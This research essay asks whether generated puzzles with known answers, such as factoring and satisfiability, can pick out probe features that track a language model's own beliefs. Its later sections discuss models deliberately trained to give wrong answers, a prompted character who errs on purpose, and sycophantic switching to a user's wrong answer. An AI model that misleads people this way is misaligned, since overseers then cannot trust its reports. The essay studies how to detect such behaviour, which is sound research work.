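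Asking for a witness works for both answers when the question is whether a number has a factor in a given range, but most unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short witness. A model that cannot produce a witness may still have a sound reason for its answer. For example, it might have used the Miller–Rabin test to show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

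## Whether the model knows the answer

A puzzle label helps identify the feature that tracks a model's beliefs only if the model has a belief about the puzzle. Whether it has one depends on the model, the size of the puzzle, and whether the model can write out its reasoning or run other software.

### Three ranges of difficulty

Suppose a researcher has two candidate features, one that tracks what the model believes and one that tracks what a person would say. Small puzzles are easy enough for people to solve unaided. Larger ones may be solvable by the model but not by people, and the largest by neither. If true and false statements are equally common, the features should match the labels about this often:

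| Feature | People and the model can solve it | Only the model can | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | nearly always | nearly always | half the time |
| What a person would say | nearly always | half the time | half the time |

Only problems in the middle range separate the two features. The labels for 600-digit products of two primes are certain, but each feature can match them only by luck, about 500 times in 1,000, give or take 16. Choosing the feature with the best score on these problems would do more harm than good. The best of 1,024 independent candidates would match about 550 of the 1,000 labels by luck, and one that did much better would probably be detecting a label leak.

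A person with a computer can solve much larger puzzles, such as factoring a 59-digit number, almost instantly. Language models seem unable to do this reliably without running software. A feature for "what a person with a computer would say" would therefore agree with the model's beliefs on every puzzle the model can solve, so puzzle labels could not distinguish the two. The feature and the beliefs could still differ on questions that no software can answer, which are often the ones researchers care about.

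A person's answer also depends on how long they have to think. Most people could factor 3,551 in a few minutes with pencil and paper, but few would have an opinion about its factors at a glance. If a model does represent what a person would say, it is unclear how much thinking time that answer reflects.

### Grid puzzles, where people may still be ahead

The three ranges are based on the assumption that the model can solve whatever people can. For grid puzzles, this was probably false of the models researchers tested in 2025 and early 2026.

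Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models 21 kinds of puzzle from a popular collection, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. GPT-5 did best, solving 83.8% of the puzzles at the "trivial" level, 69.5% at "human easy", 58.1% at "human normal" and 5.7% (6 out of 105) at "human hard". The levels are set by grid size and clue density, not measured human success rates, but people do play these puzzles for fun.

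*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles from an online community whose members make them for one another to solve. The puzzles cover 20 varieties, including Sudoku, and each has exactly one solution. When the models had to give the whole solution in one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 27.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 27.0%. GPT-5.2 did much better when it could make moves gradually and ask a program which rules it had broken. On 84 puzzles it attempted both ways, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%.

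The ten hardest tasks in BeyondBench, a benchmark of generated problems by Srivastava and colleagues, include Sudoku, graph colouring and satisfiability. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on these ten tasks, Qwen2.5-72B 33.37% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.16%. Some of the problems are small enough to solve by hand. The satisfiability formulas, for example, have 3 to 8 variables, so there are at most 256 settings to try.

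If people can solve a puzzle but the model can't, the puzzle doesn't help in choosing between the two features. A feature that simulates a person's answer is part of the model, so it can't supply a solution the model can't compute. Both features would match the label about half the time, as they do on puzzles that nobody can solve.

### Satisfiability

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and clause densities from 1 to 11. They presented each formula either as lists of numbers or as a story about ordering food for people with different tastes. The model had to find a solution or report that none existed.

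Near the satisfiability threshold, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did better on these hard formulas than the other models did on easy ones. Its reasoning resembled a solver's search. It tried a value, followed the consequences and backed up after a contradiction, but it sometimes overlooked a clause or stopped before finishing the search.

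*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) includes larger formulas. It covers 12 models, including GPT-5, and more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. The models had very limited ability to tell whether a formula was satisfiable, particularly above 25 variables. Some achieved high scores by calling nearly every formula satisfiable, so Zhang and colleagues also tested matched pairs and gave credit only if the model labelled both formulas correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and always answering "satisfiable" would get none. When each clause had only two literals, which makes satisfiability easy for a computer to determine, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored very highly even with more than 50 variables.

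The number of variables can be a misleading measure of difficulty. In *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini correctly classified 89.4% of 2,100 story puzzles without using tools, but only 65.0% of the hard ones with no solution. The puzzles average 35.8 variables, compared with Hazra and colleagues' 10, but only 20.6 clauses. If removing any clause from a set would remove the contradiction, the set has more clauses than variables. Such a contradiction in a 21-clause puzzle can therefore involve at most 20 variables, and the others are irrelevant to it.

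These results suggest that the middle range for 3-SAT, if the 2025 models had one, was between 10 and 25 variables. With 10 variables, a careful person could try all 1,024 settings. At 25 variables and a density of 4.26, the formula has about 107 clauses, and few people would finish without a mistake. None of these studies measured how well people do, so the lower end is a guess. Newer models may solve larger formulas.

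At these sizes there is no need to plant solutions, because a solver can label random formulas near the threshold almost instantly. Using a solver also avoids any traces of planting. Planting saves a great deal of computation only for formulas with several hundred variables, far more than the models in these studies could handle.

### Factoring

There seem to be no published measurements of how well general-purpose language models factor numbers. The nearest evidence comes from *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a transformer that Google DeepMind trained only for this task. The transformer receives the product in binary and starts with every digit of the two factors hidden. It guesses all the digits, hides some of them again, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

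| Maximum length of each prime | Maximum length of the product | Correct after 1,024 steps | Correct after 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 30 bits (about 9 digits) | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 bits | 40 bits (about 12 digits) | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 bits | 68 bits (about 20 digits) | 0% | 0% |

The network for 34-bit primes had 12 billion parameters, while the other two had 325 million each. Each extra bit in the primes roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same quality of prediction. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a kind of brute-force search. The network also benefited from having seen the same primes in other products during training.

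The group also tried Coppersmith's method, which can recover a whole prime from the leading half of its digits. This factored one of 15,523 products with exactly 68 bits. Guesses based only on the range of factors that a product's size allows would have succeeded 0.62 times on average, so the single success could easily have been luck.

A language model might do better by carrying out a factoring algorithm in writing. With trial division, it might have to try more than 1,000 primes to factor a product of two four-digit primes. Pollard's rho, a faster algorithm, takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the smaller prime, or up to about 100 for four-digit primes and 1,000 for six-digit ones. Each step involves squaring a number and taking a remainder. A model that did this correctly 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost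 never. By this rough estimate, a model that reasons in writing but runs no code would begin to fail at products of around 8 to 12 digits.

### One pass, written reasoning or a solver

A language model can reach an answer in a single pass over the text, by writing out its reasoning, or by running a solver. A probe that reads the activations at the end of a statement can detect only an answer that the model has worked out by then. If the model needs 10,000 words of reasoning to decide whether a formula has a solution, the probe won't detect the answer, even if the model answers correctly after that reasoning.

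In a single pass, each token goes once through a fixed number of layers, so the model can't perform more consecutive steps on a longer puzzle. Hazra and colleagues summarise theoretical work showing that such a model can't solve even two-literal satisfiability at every size, unless the complexity classes L and NL are equal. Written reasoning removes this limit because the model can use what it has written as input to further steps. With enough correct steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that has a fast algorithm.

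Models can do simple addition in a single pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies from 98.5% to 100% on addition and subtraction for four models not trained to follow instructions. Longer numbers are harder. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most of the leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made a noticeable number of errors when adding two 20-digit numbers. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually wrote a short program to find the sum.

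A model would need multiplication and division for factoring. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no written reasoning did very well on addition but very poorly on these operations. None scored above 60% on a measure based on the size of the error. Reasoning models did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

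The difference is even larger for puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 81 of the 300 puzzles in Waugh's test at its highest reasoning setting, but only one with reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved only one without extended reasoning.

These scores could hide a lot of partial knowledge, because a solution counts only if every move is correct. The median puzzle needs 54 moves. A model that got each move right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 0.3% of such puzzles, which is the rate Waugh measured. A model might therefore be able to judge a true/false statement about one square in a single pass even when it can't produce the whole solution, but the benchmark did not include such statements.

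To study answers that take written reasoning, a researcher has to read the activations after the model has reasoned. By then the text may reveal the answer. Once the model has written that 3,551 = 53 × 67, a reader can check it and would agree, so a feature for human opinion would also match the label. The same is true after a solver returns a satisfying assignment. Even if the solver only reports that a formula has no solution, a person would probably believe it. Reasoning and tools let a model solve more puzzles, but they also make people's opinions match the truth again.

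Srivastava and colleagues report that, without tools, overall accuracy on BeyondBench was 16.81% lower for GPT-5 and 43.95% lower for GPT-5-nano. A score from a model with tools is therefore weak evidence of what a probe could find at the end of the statement.

### Choosing the size from an accuracy curve

To find the middle range, a researcher can measure how accuracy changes with puzzle size:

1. Generate several hundred true/false statements at each of many sizes, half of them true.
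2. Ask the model about each one under the conditions in which the probe will read it. If the probe will read the statement alone, the model must answer immediately, without written reasoning or tools.
3. Record accuracy separately for true and false statements.
4. Give the same kinds of statements to people, with a time limit and no computer.
5. Choose a size at which the model does much better than people, and generate new puzzles of that size for the probes.

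Guessing inflates a model's accuracy. If the model knows the answer to a fraction k of the statements and guesses the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. A model that is right 75% of the time knows the answer to only half of the statements. A feature that tracked its beliefs perfectly would also match about 75% of the labels, so researchers should not reject a candidate feature just because it falls short of 100%.

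Puzzle size also determines how many statements the test needs. For a feature that matches a fraction a of the labels to score three standard deviations above chance, the test needs about (1.5/(a − 0.5))² statements, which is 36 at 75% accuracy and 900 at 55%. Smaller puzzles need fewer statements, but it is more likely that people can solve them.

The useful range of difficulty may be narrow. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after 16,384 steps fell from 87.6% to 8.3% when the primes grew by just five bits, or one and a half decimal digits. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found that accuracy on logic problems tends to collapse within certain intervals of complexity, and that these intervals differ even within one family of models. Google's Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters each had two such intervals, while those with 1 and 27 billion had one. Larger models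 did not always stay accurate up to a higher complexity. Researchers therefore have to measure how accuracy changes with difficulty separately for each model.

A model can fail a puzzle for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as running out of space before it finishes its answer. To prevent this, BeyondBench estimates the solution's length in advance and reduces the puzzle's size by 20% at a time until the solution fits comfortably. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks takes 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning. A true/false answer avoids this problem, unless the model reasons at length first.

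### The trouble with keeping only correct answers

Keeping only the puzzles that the model answers correctly, on the assumption that it knows those answers, favours puzzles that it can answer by a shortcut.

Repeating each question removes most lucky guesses, but it can also increase the share of correct answers that come from a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 200 of 1,000 statements. The model can solve 80 of the others and guesses the remaining 720, getting half of them right. It answers 640 correctly, and 200 of those, or 31%, come from the shortcut. The researcher then asks each question five times and keeps only the statements that the model always gets right. If the guesses are independent, only about 22 of the guessed statements remain, and the shortcut accounts for 66% of the roughly 302 statements kept.

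There are several such shortcuts in satisfiability problems. Formulas with many clauses usually have no solution, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may associate long prompts with the answer "unsatisfiable". According to *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), the numbers of nouns and sentences in a logic problem written in ordinary language are often enough to predict the answer. Except for R1, the models Hazra and colleagues tested also did better on formulas with many solutions, which are easier to satisfy by trial and error. Keeping only the models' correct answers would therefore favor these formulas.

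A better method is to choose a size from the accuracy curve and keep every new puzzle of that size, including the ones the model gets wrong. This removes the extra bias from selection, but the model can still use any shortcut that works at that size. Fixing the number of variables and clauses near the threshold makes counting them useless as a shortcut. The researcher can also choose hard formulas by how long a solver takes on them, which doesn't depend on the model's answers.

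A researcher who already knows of a shortcut can control for it more directly. A program can apply the shortcut to many puzzles and keep equal numbers that the shortcut gets right and wrong, both among the true statements and among the false ones. The shortcut is then right exactly half the time, so a model that still does well must be using something else.

Labels restricted to correct answers also cannot distinguish a feature for what the model believes from one for what it is about to say. The accuracy curve has a related weakness because it measures what the model says. A model that knew an answer but gave a different one would appear not to know it.

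## Choosing between candidate features with puzzle labels

To choose between candidate features, a researcher scores each one against the puzzle labels and keeps the winner:

1. List the candidates. They might come from CCS, from probes trained on easy facts, or from both. A CCS direction counts as two candidates, one for each orientation.
2. Generate labelled statements, half of them true, with one statement per puzzle. Two statements about the factors of the same number aren't independent, because a model that has factored the number will know both answers.
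3. Run the model on each statement and record every candidate's score.
4. Convert the scores to answers. Since half of the statements are true, the researcher can count the higher half of a candidate's scores as "true".
5. Keep the candidate whose answers match the most labels, and measure its accuracy again on new puzzles.

The winning candidate's first score is usually a little too high, because the candidate won partly by luck. Scoring it again on the new puzzles corrects for this and can also show that every candidate is poor. If the model answers 80% of the statements correctly but the best candidate matches only 60% of the labels, the feature the researcher wants is probably not on the list.

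### How many labels it takes

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, the most that Burns considered. One is always right, and the others give independent random answers that are right half the time. Each label rules out about half of the remaining random candidates, so after 20 labels an average of 1,023/2²⁰, or about 0.001, random candidates remain.

A feature that tracks the model's beliefs will make mistakes, because the model does. If it is right 80% of the time, the researcher can't reject a candidate for one wrong answer and has to compare totals. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can distort these. For a candidate that is right with probability p on each of n independent statements, the chance that its measured accuracy exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The same limit applies to falling short by t or more. The number of labels follows in four steps:

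1. Draw a line at 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. The right candidate wins if it finishes above the line and all the guessers finish below it.
2. A candidate that ends up on the wrong side has missed its expected accuracy by at least 0.15. The chance of this is at most exp(−2n × 0.15²) = exp(−0.045n).
3. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 candidates does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, 1,024 × exp(−0.045n). Mathematicians call this step a union bound.
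4. Setting the sum to 1% gives n ≈ 256.

If some competing features are shortcuts that are right 70% of the time, the cutoff moves to 75%, the margin shrinks to 0.05, and the same calculation gives about 2,300 labels. For a shortcut that is right 78% of the time, it gives about 58,000. These estimates are conservative. When the competing features perform at chance, a closer approximation gives about 80 labels instead of 256.

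Extra candidates require few extra labels, because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Burns expects there to be few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, and expect models to represent superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict text from the internet. Even a million candidates would raise the number of labels needed only from 256 to about 410.

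Generating the labels would also take less time than running the language model on the instances. At the speed that Gal and colleagues measured for 500-variable formulas, a program would produce 2,300 labelled instances in under half a minute and 58,000 in about ten minutes.

A harder problem than getting enough labels is that some rival features may match the labels as well as the truth feature does, and then no number of labels can separate them.

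### Rivals that match the labels

The simplest such rival is a feature that detects an artifact. In the formulas that trained NeuroUNSAT, a feature that detects whether a formula contains one of the three small contradictions would have matched every label. Tests with simple classifiers can catch such leaks before the researcher uses the labels.

Another rival is a feature for "this looks like a well-formed puzzle". Altering a true statement to make a false one can make it look malformed. For example, "The prime factors of 3,551 are 53 and 69" looks wrong because 69 isn't prime. A feature that detects such flaws would match the label without any factoring.

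Something similar happens with ordinary facts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly, but they scored true negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false, and false ones as true. A feature that tracks whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. In the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of statement.

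The researcher can test for such features by putting "It is false that" in front of half the statements. This reverses their labels without changing how well-formed the puzzles are. A feature that responds only to the puzzle's form will then be right about half the time.

The hardest rival to exclude is a feature that represents what a person who knows the generator's answer would say. Text on the internet includes plenty of quiz-setters and teachers with answer keys, so representing what such people would say could help a model predict text. This feature would match every label that the model can work out, because the label is what the person knows. Outside puzzles, where there is no answer key, it might switch to representing popular opinion, and a researcher who had selected it would then have a feature that fails on the claims that matter.

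There are two replies to this objection. First, the model never sees the answer key, so it has to solve a new puzzle itself to represent the insider's answer. The feature would therefore carry the model's own knowledge, at least about puzzles. Second, the researcher can introduce an insider who makes mistakes. For example, the prompt might include the sentence "The author of this puzzle believes that the smaller factor ends in 7", with a belief that is correct in half of the prompts. A feature for the insider's opinion should follow the stated belief, while a feature for the model's own view should follow the arithmetic. Because the puzzles are generated from known factors, the researcher can produce any number of these prompts with correct labels.

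These replies don't rule out a character who is reliable about mathematics and unreliable about something else. An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how such a character can escape detection. They showed the model Chinchilla-70B examples of a character called Alice sorting short texts by topic, then asked it to sort others. Alice was always right except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The researchers then trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

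The CCS probes did fairly well on the 13 other topics, but on companies almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer instead of the real topic. The other label-free methods mostly gave the real topic. A researcher with labels for only the 13 other topics would have had little basis for telling which CCS probes would follow Alice on companies. Puzzle labels would likewise give little basis for telling a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the beliefs of a character who is right about factoring and wrong about politics.

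### Training with the labels or checking with them

A researcher could use the puzzle labels to train a new probe instead of choosing from a list. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems, discussed the general version of this choice with Burns in 2022. He argued that adding any available labels can only make a label-free method more likely to work. But if the method performs well only with the labels, it has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of the labelled examples.

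Christiano saw two ways of combining labels with logical consistency. Researchers could search for consistent features and use labels to check them, or train on labels and use consistency as the check. He wasn't sure which was better and thought researchers should explore both. Burns was unsure what the second option would look like. He said that if a probe trained on labels turned out to be consistent, this would not provide much additional information.

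A linear probe trained on puzzle labels from Llama-3.1-8B activations has 4,096 weights, so it can in principle fit almost any labels for fewer than 4,096 statements, even random ones. A generator can prevent this by supplying 100,000 statements, but more puzzles of the same kind don't prevent the probe from learning a direction that is only meaningful for puzzles. Training searches through every possible direction, and one that detects an artifact of the puzzles may be among the easiest to find.

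Checking is more restrictive than training because a choice among 1,024 candidates takes only 10 bits from the labels, which leaves little room to fit the puzzles' peculiarities. If the candidates came from ordinary text, each also tracks something outside puzzles. However, checking can't find a feature that is missing from the list, and it gradually becomes training if the researcher keeps revising the candidates to improve their scores.

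Burns's doubt about checking probes for consistency seems mostly right, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no property can pass the CCS test. But the check can still reject a probe. If a probe trained on puzzles gives an ordinary claim and its negation the same score, it isn't tracking whether that claim is true.

Another participant suggested a stronger test based on implications. If a feature marks both "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. Puzzles supply many such implications. For example, if the smaller factor is above 50, it is also above 40. Christiano thought that stricter consistency checks would easily rule out most rival features if the model represents truth simply. Farquhar and colleagues are less hopeful, because a simulated character's beliefs are naturally consistent too.

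Christiano thought the choice between labels and consistency mattered less than how simply the model represents truth. If a direction in the activations represents truth, answering honestly is simpler than almost any way of imitating honesty, and both approaches should find that direction. He thought such a direction was more likely than not to exist, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns put the chance at 75–80%, including cases where developers have to change the prompt or the training to create one.

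### Models taught to give wrong answers

Some evidence on these questions comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to make mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 sets of true/false questions, five of them about arithmetic, and trained a separate copy of each of eight models on each set. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, a copy prompted with "Bob" learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

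The group trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, but in Bob's the two can differ. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's each probe recovered.

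In the harder version of the test, the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For arithmetic, difficulty depended on the size of the numbers. Like CCS, the most successful type of probe used pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer, but it was trained with labels. The table shows the share of the gap it recovered.

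| Task | Alice to Bob, all difficulties | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 71% | 73% |
| Squaring | 80% | 75% |
| Average, including other subjects | 89% | 75% |

The probes mostly followed the truth instead of the model's output, which is encouraging for puzzle labels. A program generated the arithmetic questions and their answers, and a direction found with labels for small numbers usually worked for larger ones too. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing is at least 95% of the best at any layer.

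These results also favour using labels for training. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it was fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was fitted to all the questions. It is attractive mainly because it can use unlabelled questions, but here adding them made it worse. It was also sensitive to wording. When the phrasing of the questions was varied for one model, Mistral 7B, CCS fell from recovering 67% of the gap to none, while the probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favour, CCS rarely found a direction that worked for Alice but then followed Bob's mistakes.

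Mallen and colleagues also tested ten million random directions, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Directions that separated true from false reasonably well were somewhat common. So it is too optimistic to assume that every wrong candidate performs at chance, and a researcher should plan for a few thousand labels instead of a few hundred.

Bob's mistakes came from brief extra training on a single task, so a model that learned to mislead people during normal training might represent the truth differently. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. More importantly for puzzles, each probe was trained and tested on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels for sums can select a feature that also works for capital cities.

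*Split Personality Training* (2026), a later project that cites this work, replaces the probe with a second personality inside the model. The paper describes training this personality to report the model's knowledge, with direct access to the model's internal states. Puzzle labels could test the personality's reports just as they test a probe's outputs.

### From arithmetic to ordinary claims

Whether a feature chosen on puzzles works elsewhere depends on how the model stores truth. In the extreme case from the first section, where every fact has its own axis, each label fixes the sign of only one axis, so no number of factoring labels would fix the sign of an axis for a fact about history. If the model has one direction for truth in general, puzzle labels could select it for every subject.

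In the closest test of this, Poulis and colleagues compared probes for arithmetic with probes for facts about cities. Their arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations on whole numbers below 100, such as "37 + 15 = 52". A probe trained only on one-operation statements reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities. When the researchers prompted the model to judge whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0.

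Two-operation statements gave a weaker result at first, but with such an instruction they produced probes that averaged 0.96 on the city facts. This is surprising because the activations for true and false two-operation statements overlapped heavily. It suggests that a task the model handles poorly can still yield a direction that works well on easier claims, which would help if the only useful puzzles are ones the model often gets wrong.

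Probes transferred much less well to harder tasks. Those trained on one operation did noticeably worse on two and worse still on three. The same happened with city facts when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations did contain information about the answer, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

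The best layer also depends on the task. Probes for city facts worked from the early or middle layers, while those for arithmetic needed later ones. At layer 12, a probe for one-operation arithmetic scored only about 0.65. A researcher who used puzzle labels at that layer might reject a feature that tracks facts well, because the model has not finished the arithmetic by then. Prompts matter too, since the directions for city facts with and without an instruction were almost at right angles. Each combination of layer and prompt should therefore count as a separate set of candidates. Trying ten combinations instead of one would raise the number of labels needed from 256 to a little over 300.

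Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not check what the models answered. Statements with more steps were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The logical statements, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", are the most similar to puzzles. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

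Probes trained on just one of the five kinds of truth failed almost completely on sycophantic answers, scoring about 0.55 at detecting them. The group had asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the data together, including the sycophantic answers, did well on everything. The model therefore had a direction that worked across all of these cases, but training on a single kind of truth had failed to find it.

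The same study found directions that worked for only one kind of truth. The researchers removed the most general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were accurate on the kind of truth they were trained on, but close to chance on the others. A direction like this for mathematics, if a model has one, would pass every test on puzzles but be useless for other kinds of truth.

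Ying and colleagues used a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity to predict how well a probe would transfer. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer. The measure equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the target statements. One of those probes is trained on labeled statements from the target subject, so the measure can't predict transfer to claims that nobody can label.

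Other results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU. A clean source of labels may therefore be more useful than one that resembles the target. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes failed to transfer between many tasks, although they did transfer among three sets of factual questions. Poulis and colleagues point out that the probes in this line of work predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is a different task from judging whether a statement in the prompt is true.

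None of these experiments used planted factoring, satisfiability or graph problems to choose a feature. The arithmetic trials come closest, and they worked best on sums simple enough for anyone to label.

### Puzzles as one source among several

The case against relying on puzzles is that they are too unlike the claims that matter. Judging whether a number has a factor below some limit takes a long calculation with a definite answer, while judging whether a company's plan would harm its customers takes knowledge, interpretation and a forecast. Even within arithmetic, a few extra steps made the probes in Poulis and colleagues' study unreliable. Canavan and colleagues had similar trouble when they moved from number comparisons to harder tasks.

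Puzzles are worth including because the ones only the model can solve separate its view from a person's, which ordinary facts often can't do. A researcher can also change a puzzle's setting without making its label less certain. For example, to cover sycophancy, the generator can add a user who claims to have a doctorate in mathematics and insists on a wrong factor.

The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their data supports combining sources. Each kind of labelled statement can rule out a different sort of rival:

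| Labelled statements | Rival they can rule out |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that only the model can solve | What a typical person would say |
| Ordinary facts | A direction that works only on puzzles |
| Puzzles with "It is false that" in front | "This looks like a well-formed puzzle" |
| Puzzles with a mistaken expert in the prompt | The opinion of a character in the prompt |
| Puzzles that the model has learned to answer wrongly | What the model is about to say |

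Puzzles seem more useful for rejecting candidates than for finding them. If a feature fails on puzzles the model can solve, in a layer where the model has already computed the answer, it doesn't track everything the model believes. A feature that passes might still be specific to mathematics, so the researcher should require it to do well on each source of labels separately. A high average isn't enough, because an excellent score on thousands of generated puzzles could hide a poor score on a few hundred facts.

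The researcher should also keep at least one subject out of the selection and use it as the final test. For example, one could choose a feature using puzzles and geography, then test it on medical questions that specialists have answered. If the feature fails there, adding more puzzles is unlikely to help, and the researcher needs labels from a subject closer to medicine.
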